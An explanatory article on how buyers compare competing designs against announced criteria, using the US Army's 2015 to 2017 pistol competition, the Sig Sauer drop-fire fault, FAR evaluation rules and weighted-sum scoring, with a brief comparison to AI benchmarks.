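# Choosing between competing designs on fixed criteria when the measurements miss the real hazard

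## What it means to judge competing designs on fixed criteria

Judging competing designs on fixed criteria means announcing which qualities will count, and roughly how much, before comparing the designs. Governments buy weapons, vehicles and services this way. Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a similar way when they publish a set of tasks and a scoring rule, then run every system on those tasks. The method keeps a contest fair, but a design can do well on every criterion and still carry a danger that none of them covered. The method's use in US defence purchasing is unusually well documented, because losing bidders can challenge a result and the challenges leave a public record.

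### From a need to an award

In August 2015 the US Army invited manufacturers to offer a new service pistol. *Glock, Inc* (2017), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the steps of that competition. GAO is the audit agency of Congress and also rules on complaints about federal contracts.

The Army needed a handgun with its ammunition and accessories. That need is too loose to test, so a buyer turns it into requirements, which are statements of what the product must do. One was that the pistol should fire many rounds without stopping. This requirement led to the criterion of reliability. A criterion is a quality on which the buyer judges the rival designs, and the buyer announces it before the judging. (Procurement officials call criteria "evaluation factors" and divide them into subfactors.) Each criterion needs a measure, which is the test, count or rating that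 stands for it. The Army chose mean rounds between stoppages (MRBS), the average number of shots a gun fires between interruptions that the user can clear. It set aside 12,500 rounds for the full-size pistols, enough to judge with 90 per cent confidence whether a design reached an MRBS of 2,000. Evaluators then converted the results into ratings in words and rated both finalists "outstanding".

The Army listed nine factors in descending order of importance. Technical test results came first, manufacturing plans sixth and price seventh. Reliability was only part of the first factor. A factor's weight can be a share of the total score or, as here, a stated rank. The Army also announced that all the other factors together mattered significantly more than price.

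Five companies submitted nine proposals by February 2016. In August the Army narrowed the field to a "competitive range", the proposals worth further talks, which included one design from Glock and one from Sig Sauer. After those talks it rated both designs on the announced factors. The source selection authority, the official with the final say, judged Sig Sauer's proposal slightly better technically and about $103 million cheaper. In a best-value trade-off, a buyer may pay more for a better design, within the announced criteria, but the official found nothing in Glock's proposal that would justify the higher price. In January 2017 the Army told Glock that Sig Sauer had won the only award. Glock filed a bid protest, a losing bidder's formal challenge to the conduct or result of a government competition, and GAO denied it that June.

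### Thresholds, gates and hazards

Requirements often specify both a threshold, which is the minimum acceptable value, and an objective, which is the higher value the buyer wants. For example, a buyer might require 2,000 rounds between stoppages but want 5,000. A design that falls between the two is acceptable, but it gains an advantage over a rival at 2,000 only if the criteria give credit for exceeding the threshold.

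A gate, unlike a weight, is a test that a design must pass to stay in the contest, whatever its other scores. In the pistol competition, an "unacceptable" rating on any factor or subfactor made a proposal ineligible, so a low price could not offset a failed reliability test, as it might have with weights alone. Buyers have to announce gates too. *Decoding a Revolution* (Panichelli, 2026) points out that recent federal rules on "phased acquisition", a procedure that divides a complex or risky purchase into stages, require agencies to state beforehand what a bidder must do to advance.

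The tests behind these scores are broadly of two kinds. In a developmental test, engineers check whether a design meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions. In an operational test, typical users try the design under conditions close to those of use. The Army's plan for the pistol included elements of both. In the first phase, testers fired the guns from a static mount, which removes the effect of the shooter's unsteady hand. For a later phase, the Army planned a course in which a standing shooter would fire at a target 15 metres away, move behind a barricade, reload quickly and fire again. That course is closer to an operational test because it exposes faults that appear only when a person is holding the weapon and hurrying.

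None of this guarantees that the tests will detect what is most dangerous about a design. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a design that can cause serious harm or mission failure in use, and a failure mode is a particular way in which a design fails. A cartridge that jams in the chamber is one failure mode of a pistol, and a count of stoppages captures it well. Another is a shot that goes off when nobody has touched the trigger, which the same count can miss completely because the gun has not stopped working. Construct validity is test designers' term for how well a measure captures the quality it is meant to represent. The stoppage count may have high construct validity as a measure of reliability, but reliability is not the quality at issue when a pistol fires by itself. The buyer would need another criterion, or a broader one, rather than a better measure of the chosen one.

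### Why buyers commit themselves in advance

Buyers fix their criteria in advance largely to treat bidders equally, even if freedom to add criteria later would catch more hazards. According to GAO, a fundamental principle of government procurement is that bidders compete on an equal basis, which includes a common basis for preparing their proposals. A company that designed for low weight has a fair grievance if it learns after the tests that the buyer cared mostly about range.

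Favouritism is the more serious worry, because an official who may choose the criteria after seeing the entries can pick a winner first and then find the qualities on which it leads. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, bars officials from any conduct that favours one bidder over another, and from leaking a bidder's technical solution or, without permission, its price (quoted in Edwards and Nash, 2026, *FAR Part 15 Is (Almost) Overhauled*). A fixed list of criteria supports these bans by giving a later reviewer something to check the decision against. Evaluators must document the strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks behind their judgement in the contract file (FAR *15.305 Proposal evaluation*, 2026). When a bidder protests, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reads the file to check whether the agency acted reasonably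 and kept to the criteria it had announced, but does not redo the evaluation.

O'Reilly's *Establishing the Relative Importance of Evaluation Factors and Subfactors*, a chapter of a handbook for practitioners, explains that announcing the factors also helps companies decide whether to bid and which areas to emphasise, and helps the government get the kind of proposal it wants. But the handbook's argument implies that a company concentrating on what earns points has less effort left for qualities that earn none.

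Fixed criteria still leave an agency some discretion. Under the codified *Subpart 15.3* of the FAR, an agency must state all the factors that will affect the award and their relative importance, including whether the non-price factors together are significantly more important than price, about equal to it or significantly less important. It need not disclose its rating method, which may use numbers, colours, adjectives or ranks. The Army's supplement, *5115.304 Evaluation factors and significant subfactors*, is stricter. It rules out points and percentages as a way of stating importance, and allows only the "absolute minimum number of factors". A short list is easier to apply and defend, but many properties of a weapon will not be listed separately, and evaluators who want to consider one of them must do so under a broader factor.

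### The rule against unstated criteria, and its limit

Contracting officials may not announce one evaluation scheme and then follow another unless they tell the bidders about the change and let them submit proposals under the new scheme. This is the system's central legal rule, and GAO repeated it in the Glock case.

The Army broke that rule during the pistol competition. Bidders who offered a second, compact pistol had to submit it for a 1,500-round reliability test. The Army's solicitation (the document that invites bids and lists the criteria) said that the 90 per cent confidence requirement would not apply to so short a test. After the firing, officials noticed that 1,500 rounds could not yield a result at that confidence level. They decided that they had always intended the requirement to apply, found the data unusable and left the subfactor unrated for both bidders. GAO said that the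 Army had applied an unstated criterion and then waived it. The protest still failed because a protester must also show prejudice, meaning a substantial chance of winning the award had the agency followed its own rules, and Glock, the protester, did not explain what it would have done differently. An agency can therefore depart from its announced criteria and keep its result if the departure did not affect the loser's chances.

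The rule also has a limit, since evaluators may consider matters that the solicitation does not name if they are "logically encompassed by, or related to, the stated evaluation criteria". Glock had complained that the Army gave extra weight to the manual safety, the lever that blocks a pistol from firing. GAO disagreed. The Army had told bidders that its assessment of ergonomics would include how well users could operate the safety, and had warned that it could disqualify proposals for "safety issues". Much of the passage is blacked out in the public version of the decision, so an outsider cannot judge how far the evaluators went beyond the announced wording.

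The two rulings give some idea of how far evaluators can go beyond the wording of the announced criteria. The concern about the safety lever fell under a broad heading that the Army had published. The confidence requirement was also closely related to a published heading, since it concerned how to read a reliability test, but the Army had expressly excluded it. Broad criteria therefore leave evaluators room to respond to what they find, while precise ones can rule out even a sensible correction. Bidders, however, benefit from precision, because an engineer learns much less about what to build from "safety issues" than from a requirement of 2,000 rounds between stoppages.

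### The rules since the 2025 overhaul

Part 15 of the FAR, which governs negotiated contracts, is being rewritten. In April 2025 an executive order called for a simpler regulation, and the FAR Council, which writes it, began posting model replacement text. Agencies adopted the text through "deviations", formal permissions to depart from the codified version. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, instructed buyers at the General Services Administration, a large civilian purchasing agency, to use the model text from 3 November 2025. The law firm Wiley reported in its alert of 25 September 2026, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, that virtually all federal agencies have adopted such deviations. On 18 September 2026 the council published its proposal to make the new Part 15 permanent. Comments are open until 19 October, and the council has given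 no date for a final rule.

The ban on unstated criteria should outlast the rewrite because it comes from statute, which a regulation cannot repeal. Under the codified text, agencies must assess proposals "solely on the factors and subfactors specified in the solicitation". Koses lists the statutes on evaluation factors and on awarding contracts among those the new text retains.

A change to the definition of "deficiency" may matter more for hazards. Under the codified rules, a deficiency can be a material failure to meet a requirement, or a combination of significant weaknesses that raises the risk of poor performance to an unacceptable level. The new definition drops the reference to unacceptable risk. According to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026), a deficiency under the proposed version would be a failure to conform to a material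 term of the solicitation. Evaluators would find it harder to call a design deficient if it met every stated term but was dangerous. They could still record the danger as a significant weakness if they could tie it to a stated factor.

The label affects what officials must tell a bidder. The Defense Department's source selection procedures of 20 August 2022, quoted in Edwards's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, require the contracting officer, once talks open, to raise any deficiency or significant weakness with each bidder in the competitive range. The overhauled text keeps that minimum, but it renames the talks "negotiations" and lets the officer hold further rounds with one bidder without offering them to the rest. A company could learn of a fault in such talks and fix it before the award. Edwards doubts that much bargaining will follow. He reads the 2022 procedures as describing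 a one-way presentation, and recalls being taught to tell bidders what was wrong but not how to fix it.

### The same arrangement in AI testing

In AI, the nearest equivalent of a solicitation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A programming benchmark might give every model the same several hundred faulty programs, with automatic checks that accept or reject each repair. The criterion is programming skill, and the measure is the share of programs the model repairs. Researchers apply weights when they average several benchmarks into one figure for a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score. Test conditions matter here, as they did with the static mount. Each model works inside a harness, the software that presents tasks, supplies tools and records results, and a model with better tools may solve more tasks.

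The people who run benchmarks keep to the announced tasks because results need to be comparable. If they add or drop tasks after seeing the answers, the new scores cannot be compared with the old ones, and readers cannot easily tell a correction from a favour to one developer. No statute requires them to keep the tasks fixed, and a company with a low score cannot appeal to the GAO. They are also free to publish a separate test at any time, unlike a buyer halfway through a procurement.

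### When the hazard turns up late

Suppose an army is comparing two trucks on payload, range, reliability and price. After the tests, one truck leads. An engineer then notices that a fuel line in that truck rubs against the frame and could start a fire, a risk that none of the four criteria cover.

The evaluators can argue that the stated criteria logically include the danger. If "reliability" means only the distance between breakdowns, that argument is weak, and the company that built the truck may protest if it loses on those grounds. The buyer can instead amend the solicitation, tell every bidder still in the contest and accept revised proposals. Under the codified rules, the contracting officer must cancel the competition and start again if the amendment is so substantial that other companies would probably have bid had they known of it. In the pistol contest, eleven months passed between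 the deadline for proposals and the award, so a restart could mean a long delay over a suspicion that may prove wrong.

The rule cannot simply make an exception for genuine dangers, because a reviewer has trouble telling them from invented ones. An official who wanted the second truck to win would also claim to have found a danger in the first one after the scores were in. The restriction that stops that official from making up a reason also applies to the honest engineer. Even if the engineer's evidence about the fuel line is sound, the engineer still has to connect it to a criterion written before the truck arrived.

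## How a hazard falls outside the criteria: the US Army pistol competition

The Army awarded Sig Sauer the contract in its Modular Handgun System competition of 2015 to 2017. The ratings behind that choice did not reflect two problems with the company's pistol. The original version could fire when dropped, a fault Sig Sauer corrected before soldiers received the weapon. The pistol also stopped far more often in soldiers' hands than in controlled tests. These problems, along with some smaller ones, help show how a careful set of criteria can miss a hazard.

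### Construct validity and the ways around it

Construct validity is the match between a measure and the quality it stands for, called the construct. Reliability is a construct because testers can't observe it directly and must infer it from something they can count, such as stoppages. A measure can fall short by leaving out part of the construct or by mixing in something else. The way somebody holds a pistol can make it jam, and a test with the pistol clamped in a mount misses those jams, so its stoppage count leaves out part of what a soldier means by reliability. When people fire the pistol, the count also reflects their habits, and a badly trained group could make a sound design look poor.

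Announced criteria can miss a hazard in at least five ways. The buyer may have no scored criterion that covers it. The buyer may have a suitable criterion but test it under conditions that keep the fault from appearing, or run too few trials for it to appear. Evaluators may see a difference between two designs but lose it when they convert the results into broad ratings. Or the buyer may choose a design before the test that would reveal the fault.

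Of these, only unsuitable test conditions are strictly a failure of construct validity. A test that comes a year late, for example, may be perfectly valid but cannot affect the choice.

### The nine factors and the ratings

The first phase had nine ranked factors. The Army judged the first two on tests of sample pistols and ammunition, and the others mostly on documents. GAO lists the two finalists' final ratings, which could be outstanding, good, acceptable, marginal or unacceptable.

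| Factor | Glock | Sig Sauer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample test, technical | Acceptable | Good |
| – Initial reliability, full-size pistol | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| – Accuracy without a shooter | Marginal | Marginal |
| – Characteristics of the projectile | Good | Good |
| – Ergonomics | Acceptable | Good |
| 2. Sample test, other | Good | Acceptable |
| – Early acceptance by users | Good | Acceptable |
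| – Initial reliability, compact pistol | Not rated | Not rated |
| 3. Written technical proposal | Good | Good |
| 4. Licence rights, ammunition | Marginal | Outstanding |
| 5. Licence rights, handgun and accessories | Good | Outstanding |
| 6. Production and manufacturing | Good | Outstanding |
| 7. Price | $272.2 million | $169.5 million |
| 8. Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
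| 9. Small business participation | Good | Good |

None of the nine factors covers a pistol's tendency to fire unintentionally, but the evaluators did consider accidental shots. Glock's *Post-Award Protest and Request for Protective Order* (2017) quotes a passage from the Army's evaluation report that explains why the manual safety received particular attention. The evaluators regarded it as "a contributor to accidental or negligent discharge of the firearm" and recorded it as a weakness in Glock's design.

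The lever came under ergonomics, but no scored heading obviously covered a shot that goes off because the gun has hit the ground.

### The drop test

Sig Sauer developed its entry from the P320, a pistol it had sold to civilians and police since 2014. The P320 fires when a spring-loaded pin called the striker hits the primer, a small explosive cap in the base of the cartridge. *XM17/XM18 MHS*, an entry in the fiscal 2017 report of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports that when testers loaded the Army version with an empty case and a live primer and dropped it, the striker hit the primer and set it off. The Army directed Sig Sauer to correct the fault. The company put lighter parts in the trigger mechanism, and the pistol did not fire in later drops.

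The weight of those parts matters because a heavy trigger tends to keep moving when the rest of the gun stops. *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (Gordon, 2020), from a lawsuit against Sig Sauer by an owner of a civilian P320, cites an online gun shop's August 2017 test of four such pistols. Three fired on more than half of the drops at a certain angle, while the fourth, which had a lighter trigger, never did. The testers concluded that a pistol landing on its back with the barrel upwards could in effect pull its own trigger.

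It is less clear whether a pistol had to pass a drop test before the Army could choose it. The solicitation's clause on "safety issues" could have served as a pass/fail requirement. The detailed requirements were in separate purchase descriptions, which were controlled documents that companies had to request, according to the notice of the competition in SAM Daily (2015), a digest of federal contract notices. Neither the notice nor GAO's decision settles whether the descriptions called for a drop test or what happened if a design failed one.

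The dates suggest that the Army was dropping pistols during the competition. It tested the sample pistols from 16 February to 22 June 2016, according to DOT&E, and Gordon alleges that the Army discovered the fault on 20 April 2016, nine months before the award. That date comes from one side's pleading in a lawsuit. DOT&E doesn't date the failed drop, and reports only that Sig Sauer had modified the pistol before the product tests that began in April 2017. In Army Times' *The Army's new handgun is undergoing final testing before it's issued* (2017), General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, described the drop tests and the changes that followed, but he gave no dates either. An Army spokeswoman said in Task & Purpose's *Army, Sig Sauer ‘Confident’ In Modular Handgun System Despite Alarming DoD Report* that the failure involved "an early prototype" and that Sig Sauer fixed it "prior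 to the start of testing", which could mean the product tests or something earlier.

Sig Sauer executives gave reporters a different account in August 2017, according to Soldier Systems' *SIG SAUER Acknowledges P320 Trigger Issues With -30deg Drop, M17 MHS Unaffected*. They said the pistol had passed the military drop test with its original trigger, and that the company had proposed the lighter one as an improvement at no extra cost.

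A company document from February 2017, a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, might reconcile the two versions. In this kind of analysis, engineers list the ways a product could fail and rate how serious and likely each one is. Smoking Gun's *Court Records Reveal Sig Sauer Knew of Pistol Risks for Years* (2025), an article on a site critical of the company, quotes an entry in the analysis that the pistol passed two drop tests but "failed customer drop testing". If the customer was the Army, the pistol may have passed the standard procedure and failed a different drop test that the Army tried.

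So the Army tested for this hazard but did not score it. If passing was a condition of the award, the test could disqualify a design but gave no credit for a wide margin of safety. If Gordon's date is right, a design with a known fault also stayed in the competition. A rival that had never fired when dropped would have gained no advantage from that under the published factors.

Two triggers splintered in later trials with soldiers, and DOT&E thought this might be connected to the lighter parts used in the correction.

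### Angles, hands and ammunition

A pistol that passes a standard drop test may still fire when dropped at an angle the test leaves out. The military procedure that Sig Sauer cites calls for drops from 1.5 metres onto concrete in five orientations, which the company's *The Anatomy of P320 Safety* lists as horizontal, muzzle up, muzzle down and two positions at 45 degrees. The civilian P320 could fire when it landed at what the company described as minus 30 degrees. Soldier Systems reports that none of the standard tests the pistol had passed included that angle.

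Soldier Systems puts the number of possible orientations at 46 million, which is about what one-degree steps around three axes would give (360 × 360 × 360). Nobody can drop a pistol 46 million times, so a standard can cover only a few positions. Repeating those drops more often would not have exposed a fault at another angle. Yet the fault was not especially rare once somebody dropped the pistol in the right way. A Houston police instructor who had seen the gun shop's video dropped a P320 30 times in three different ways, and it fired four times, according to Gordon.

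The reliability test had a similar gap. In the first phase, testers fired the pistols from a fixed mount. In a later controlled product test of the winning design, in 2017, the full-size version, the XM17, averaged 1,923 rounds between stoppages with the Army's new hollow-point ammunition. When 132 shooters from all the services fired it at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 14 August to 22 September 2017, the average with the same type of ammunition fell to 336, against a requirement of 2,000.

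The requirement also has another form, a 95 per cent chance of completing a 96-hour mission without a stoppage, and this is why DOT&E counted 1,923 as a pass. If stoppages occur at random and a mission uses 99 rounds, the chance of finishing without one is

P = e^(−99/MRBS)

This gives about 95 per cent at 1,923 rounds and 74 per cent at 336, matching the percentages DOT&E reports. At the lower figure, a soldier on such a mission would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one stoppage.

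In 60 of the XM17's 120 stoppages, the slide, the moving upper part of the pistol, failed to lock to the rear after the last round. It is supposed to lock so that the shooter knows to reload. Army instructors teach a high grip that places the non-dominant hand over the lever that catches the slide, and many shooters said they were accidentally pressing it. Firing from a fixed mount could not reveal this problem because no hand is near the lever.

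Eight of the 132 shooters accounted for 75 of the 123 slide failures on the two models, so one can reasonably argue that these stoppages were due more to the shooters than to the pistol. The Army's marksmanship experts considered the problem insignificant and expected training to reduce it, and DOT&E found that stoppages of all kinds had little effect on the shooters' ability to carry on. But those who held the pistol high were following Army training, and someone who does not realise that a pistol is empty may lose time at a very bad moment. Even without the slide failures, the XM17 averaged only 708 rounds between stoppages, about a third of the requirement.

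Ammunition made a large difference too. In the 2017 product test, the XM17 averaged 343 rounds between stoppages with ball ammunition, the ordinary military cartridge with a fully jacketed bullet, and the compact XM18 averaged 197. Both pistols sometimes ejected an unfired cartridge along with the spent one, more often as the round count rose. The Army kept ball ammunition out of the trials with soldiers while engineers looked for the cause.

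An unnamed source quoted in Cox's *Army Responds to DoD Report Criticizing New Sidearm Reliability* (2018) said that the Army had encouraged companies to optimise their pistols for the hollow-point round, although this was not a formal requirement. The source added that a pistol made for that heavier bullet may perform differently with a lighter one. If so, the Army's unwritten preference may have contributed to a weakness with ammunition that the written criteria covered.

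### The unrated compact pistol

The unrated test of the compact pistol was too short to demonstrate 2,000 rounds between stoppages. Testers fired 1,500 rounds, 500 through each of three pistols. Glock had offered a single size for both roles, so it supplied three more of its full-size pistols. According to an Army passage that Glock quotes, a test of this length could demonstrate at most 651 rounds between stoppages at 90 per cent confidence, even if no stoppages occurred.

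A test too small to prove that a pistol is reliable can still show that it isn't. The XM18 later averaged 229 rounds between stoppages when soldiers fired it. At that rate, a pistol would stop six or seven times, on average, in 1,500 rounds. Glock reported that its pistol had no stoppages in the short test, but GAO's public decision does not give Sig Sauer's result. The Army did not rate the test, so it gave up whatever evidence the test contained.

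The official who chose the winner reasoned that this mattered little because compact pistols were a tiny part of the purchase. Glock replied that the pricing sheet allowed for up to 150,000 compact pistols alongside 550,000 full-size ones, or 21 per cent of the total. The Army's later plans for its own soldiers were closer to the official's view, with about 7,000 compact pistols out of 238,000.

### One rating for two stoppage rates

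The Army rated both full-size pistols "outstanding" for reliability, but Sig Sauer's had the higher stoppage rate. Giving a range of results the same rating is sensible when the differences between them don't matter in practice. GAO mentions this difference in a footnote, without figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether it mattered. The selection official probably knew of the difference, since GAO cites the official's own decision document as its source, but it had no effect on the rating.

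A difference in ergonomics had much more influence. The two pistols had identical ratings for reliability, accuracy and projectile, but on ergonomics Sig Sauer was "good" and Glock "acceptable". Their overall ratings for the first and most important factor were also "good" and "acceptable". Glock argued that the Army's concern over the safety lever had therefore lowered its rating for the whole factor. This seems plausible from the table, although the Army did not have to use a fixed formula to combine the ratings. The official cited that factor as the reason for Sig Sauer's "slight technical advantage".

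The official may still have got the order right. Glock's pistol stopped less often when fired from a mount, but users found its safety lever harder to accept, and a buyer could reasonably care more about the lever. However, the ratings alone show that Sig Sauer led on ergonomics without showing that its pistol stopped more often.

### Choosing before the second phase

The solicitation described a second phase that was much closer to real use. The Army would judge designs on six factors: accuracy when fired by a person, reliability and service life, the two kinds of licence rights, other characteristics, and price. Testers could fire up to 35,000 rounds for the reliability part alone. "Other characteristics" included reliability in extreme conditions and ease of maintenance in the field. Up to three designs could enter this phase, and the Army would choose one for production.

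The Army sent only one design forward. Because the technical ratings were so close, price mattered a great deal despite its low rank, and the selection official could not justify a premium of "over 37%" for Glock "even as a second award". That figure is a share of Glock's price; Glock's offer cost about 61 per cent more than Sig Sauer's. According to Glock, the Army said it had decided on 17 January 2017 to make a single award, two days before announcing it.

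Glock protested that the second phase required at least two competitors. GAO disagreed because "up to three" awards can mean one. It also found it reasonable for the Army to presume that Glock would not offer a competitive price later. The Army assured GAO that Sig Sauer's pistols would go through "all possible" second-phase testing before general distribution.

The testing therefore continued without the comparison. A bad result could now lead to repairs, delay or a new competition, but not to a switch to the other finalist. Glock made this point in its protest, before the product tests began. It had an obvious interest in doing so, but the argument does not depend on its pistol being better.

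Sig Sauer then adjusted the magazine, the slide and some internal parts, and the Army repeated the product test in 2018 with 82,500 rounds for each combination of pistol and ammunition. DOT&E's *XM17/XM18 MHS* for fiscal 2018 gives cautious lower estimates of the results. The compact pistol easily met the requirement of 2,000 rounds between stoppages, at 3,185 with ball and 7,833 with hollow-point ammunition. The full-size pistol improved with ball but remained below the requirement with both types, at 1,566 with ball and 1,880 with hollow-point.

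DOT&E nevertheless judged both models effective and suitable for use with hollow-point ammunition, and found that they met or exceeded their safety requirements. The repeat test could not show whether the slide would now lock for someone with a high grip, because testers fired the pistols from a stand. DOT&E advised the Army to confirm the reliability fixes when it began issuing the pistols.

These results don't show that Glock's pistol would have done better overall, because it never went through the 2017 product tests or the trials at Fort Bragg. In the first phase it stopped less often than Sig Sauer's, but it had the same marginal rating for accuracy and a weakness in its safety lever. It might have had its own trouble with ball ammunition or a high grip. The Army avoided the cost of testing a second design but gave up the chance to find out how Glock's pistol would have performed.

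### Claims that the pistol fires without a trigger pull

The drop fault is well established. DOT&E recorded it in the Army's version, and Sig Sauer acknowledged it in the civilian version and offered owners a free upgrade starting in August 2017. It is still disputed whether pistols of this family also sometimes fire in a holster or during ordinary handling, without being dropped or having the trigger pulled.

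The military rejects that claim for its own pistols. In July 2025 an airman died after a shot from an M18, as the compact model is now called, and the Air Force's Global Strike Command stopped using the pistol for about a month. The first explanation was that the pistol had gone off by itself when a colleague's duty belt hit a desk. But Terrill reported in Military Times in August 2026 that the colleague had pointed the pistol at the victim as a joke, and that three airmen faced charges of lying to investigators.

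The death prompted the Army office that runs the pistol programme to review the weapon. On 7 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that every alleged "uncommanded discharge" investigated had been traced to a trigger pull. It put firearm mishaps at less than 0.006 per cent of the pistols issued, which implies about two dozen at most among the more than 400,000 in service. Because the office is responsible for the pistol, its conclusion carries less weight than an independent one would.

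Civilian plaintiffs have brought more than 100 legal challenges over the P320, and Terrill notes that people have linked it to dozens of injuries and a handful of deaths. In many of the cases, their lawyers argue that the internal safeties do not adequately prevent the trigger from moving unintentionally. This argument is compatible with part of the military's finding, since a trigger that catches on a holster or clothing has still moved. Smoking Gun points out that Sig Sauer changed its wording in 2025, from saying in March that the pistol could not fire "without a trigger pull" to saying in July that it could not fire "without the trigger first being moved to the rear".

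The technical evidence is also mixed. The FBI examined an M18 that had fired while a Michigan State Police officer was carrying it and concluded, according to Smoking Gun, that movements common in police work could disengage one of the internal safeties. Sig Sauer points to a later report with no failures. The Army left its pistols unchanged, according to The War Zone's *Army’s Sig P320 Derived Pistols Will Remain Unchanged After Concerning FBI Report*. According to Sig Sauer's *Announcements & Statements*, the Michigan State Police selected a version of the M18 as a duty pistol in July 2025.

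Courts have not settled the question either. *Faulty Triggers or Faulty Testimony*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes a case in which the plaintiff's expert argued for a tabbed trigger, which has a small lever in its face that must also be pressed. The court excluded his opinion as speculative because he had not explained how the tab would have prevented the accident, and it ruled for Sig Sauer. The ruling was about proof of what caused one shot and did not declare the design safe. In June 2025 a judge in Philadelphia vacated a $10 million judgment against the company. A plaintiffs' lawyer quoted in ASIS International's *Vacates SIG SAUER Penalty* still calls the design unsafe.

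Evidence about civilian P320s does not apply directly to the military pistols, which all have a manual safety that many civilian ones lack. But if a fault of this kind exists, the first phase of the Army's competition was unlikely to find it. The main reliability test used five pistols of each design, held in a mount rather than a holster, and counted interruptions in firing.

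## How weights, thresholds and price produce a winner

Once a buyer has measured rival designs on several criteria, it needs a rule for choosing one. The four main rules are the weighted sum, ranked factors with ratings in words or colours, pass/fail requirements followed by the lowest price, and the best-value trade-off. The same test results can produce different winners under different rules, and the rules differ in how they treat a design that is good in most respects and dangerous in one. The US Air Force changed its rules between two contests for a refuelling tanker, and the aircraft it chose in 2011 has a camera system that still gives its operators trouble in some kinds of light.

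### The weighted sum

In a weighted sum, evaluators score a design on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the design's score on the first criterion and w₁ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. Suppose two designs have these scores out of 100:

| Criterion | Weight | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
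| First | 0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| Second | 0.3 | 80 | 78 |
| Third | 0.2 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 1.0 | 76 | 81.4 |

B wins by 5.4 points, entirely because of the criterion with the lowest weight. Each criterion adds its weight times the difference in the two designs' scores to the gap between them. The first adds nothing because the designs are tied on it. The second gives A an advantage of 0.6 points (0.3 × 2), and the third gives B an advantage of 6 (0.2 × 30). The buyer could truthfully announce that the first criterion mattered most and still choose on the third. When factors are ranked instead of weighted, a low-ranked one can also decide the result, as price did in the pistol competition.

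### Weights and ranges

The effect of a weight depends on which results earn the lowest and highest scores. Suppose a buyer of trucks gives driving range a weight of 0.3. If a truck earns 0 points for 400 kilometres and 100 points for 600, each extra kilometre adds 0.15 points to its total. If the scale runs from 0 to 1,000 kilometres instead, each kilometre adds only 0.03 points, so driving range has a fifth of the influence even though its weight is still 0.3.

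Officials struggle to say whether range matters more than price because the answer depends on how many kilometres and how many dollars are at stake. Swing weighting, a method from decision analysis, specifies those amounts. The decision-maker imagines a design with the worst plausible result on every criterion and chooses which criterion to improve first from worst to best. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The decision-maker then rates every other swing against it and divides each rating by the total to get the weights.

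Swings of 100, 60 and 40 add up to 200, so they give the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 used above. Suppose the buyer then learns that designs on the market differ only half as much on the first criterion as it had assumed. That swing may now be worth 50, and the weights become about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first criterion gets less weight because the designs differ less on it, even though the buyer cares about it as much as before.

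A government buyer can't apply the method perfectly because it has to announce how important each criterion is before it sees the entries. It can estimate the ranges from products already on sale, but if the entries turn out nearly identical on the most important criterion, most of the weight goes to a quality that barely distinguishes them.

### When other merits pay for a hazard

A weighted sum allows compensation, which means that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable for fuel economy and cargo space, but less so for a serious hazard. Suppose the buyer in the example adds a safety criterion, on which A scores 100 and B scores 20. If safety has weight w and the other weights shrink in proportion, the totals are:

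A: 76(1 − w) + 100w

B: 81.4(1 − w) + 20w

A wins only if 80w is greater than 5.4(1 − w), so w must be more than 5.4/85.4, or about 6.3 per cent. At 5 per cent, B still wins by 78.3 to 77.2, because its lead on the third criterion outweighs its hazard. Safety could easily end up with a weight of 5 per cent by accident, since that is what it would get in a list of twenty equally weighted criteria.

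The result also depends on the scoring scale. On a more forgiving scale, B might score 60 despite the same fault, and safety would then need a weight of about 11.9 per cent for A to win. A gate at 50 excludes B on the original scale, whatever the weights, but B would pass it on the forgiving scale. If nobody measures the hazard, it has zero weight and no gate.

### Numbers, words and colours

Numerical scores were once common in federal purchasing. Edwards and Nash recount in *Numerical Scoring in Source Selection* (2022) that some agencies restricted or banned them after a series of bid protests in the 1970s and 1980s, and required adjectives or colours instead. They quote a 1982 law review article by James Babin, who observed that subjective ratings had attracted far fewer protests. Babin also thought the Air Force favoured colours because they left evaluators more discretion. Fewer protests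 don't necessarily mean better choices, because a losing bidder may find less to dispute in a vague rating.

In a 2021 competition for Air Force support services, evaluators gave each proposal 5, 4, 3 or 0 points on several criteria and combined the points with a formula. The winner got 443.33 and a rival got 382.5. The evaluation board called this a 14.7 per cent difference in technical value, compared this with a price difference of 22.1 per cent (about $28 million) and recommended the more expensive proposal.

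Edwards and Nash object that the points were only labels ranked by merit. A 4 was better than a 3, but the definitions did not specify how much better, and two proposals could both earn a 4 even if one was clearly superior. A percentage calculated from such labels has no definite meaning. GAO upheld the rival's protest because the Air Force had not compared the strengths and weaknesses behind the scores.

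The same objection applies to any weighted sum whose scores are only labels. The calculation for A and B makes sense only if a step from 60 to 70 is worth as much as one from 80 to 90. Edwards and Nash also present the opposing view, quoting a textbook in which von Winterfeldt and Edwards argue that judgements are always imprecise, whether or not people express them in numbers, and that numbers at least make them easy to combine.

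Verbal ratings pose a different problem, because evaluators often have to use bands to convert a measurement into a rating. When the Army compared semi-automatic sniper rifles in 2005, it fired 6,000 rounds from each bidder's samples and calculated a reliability percentage from the critical failures. A rifle needed at least 80 per cent to stay in the contest. A score between 80 and 87 per cent was acceptable but rated "unsatisfactory", 87 to 90 was "satisfactory", and higher scores were "good" or "excellent".

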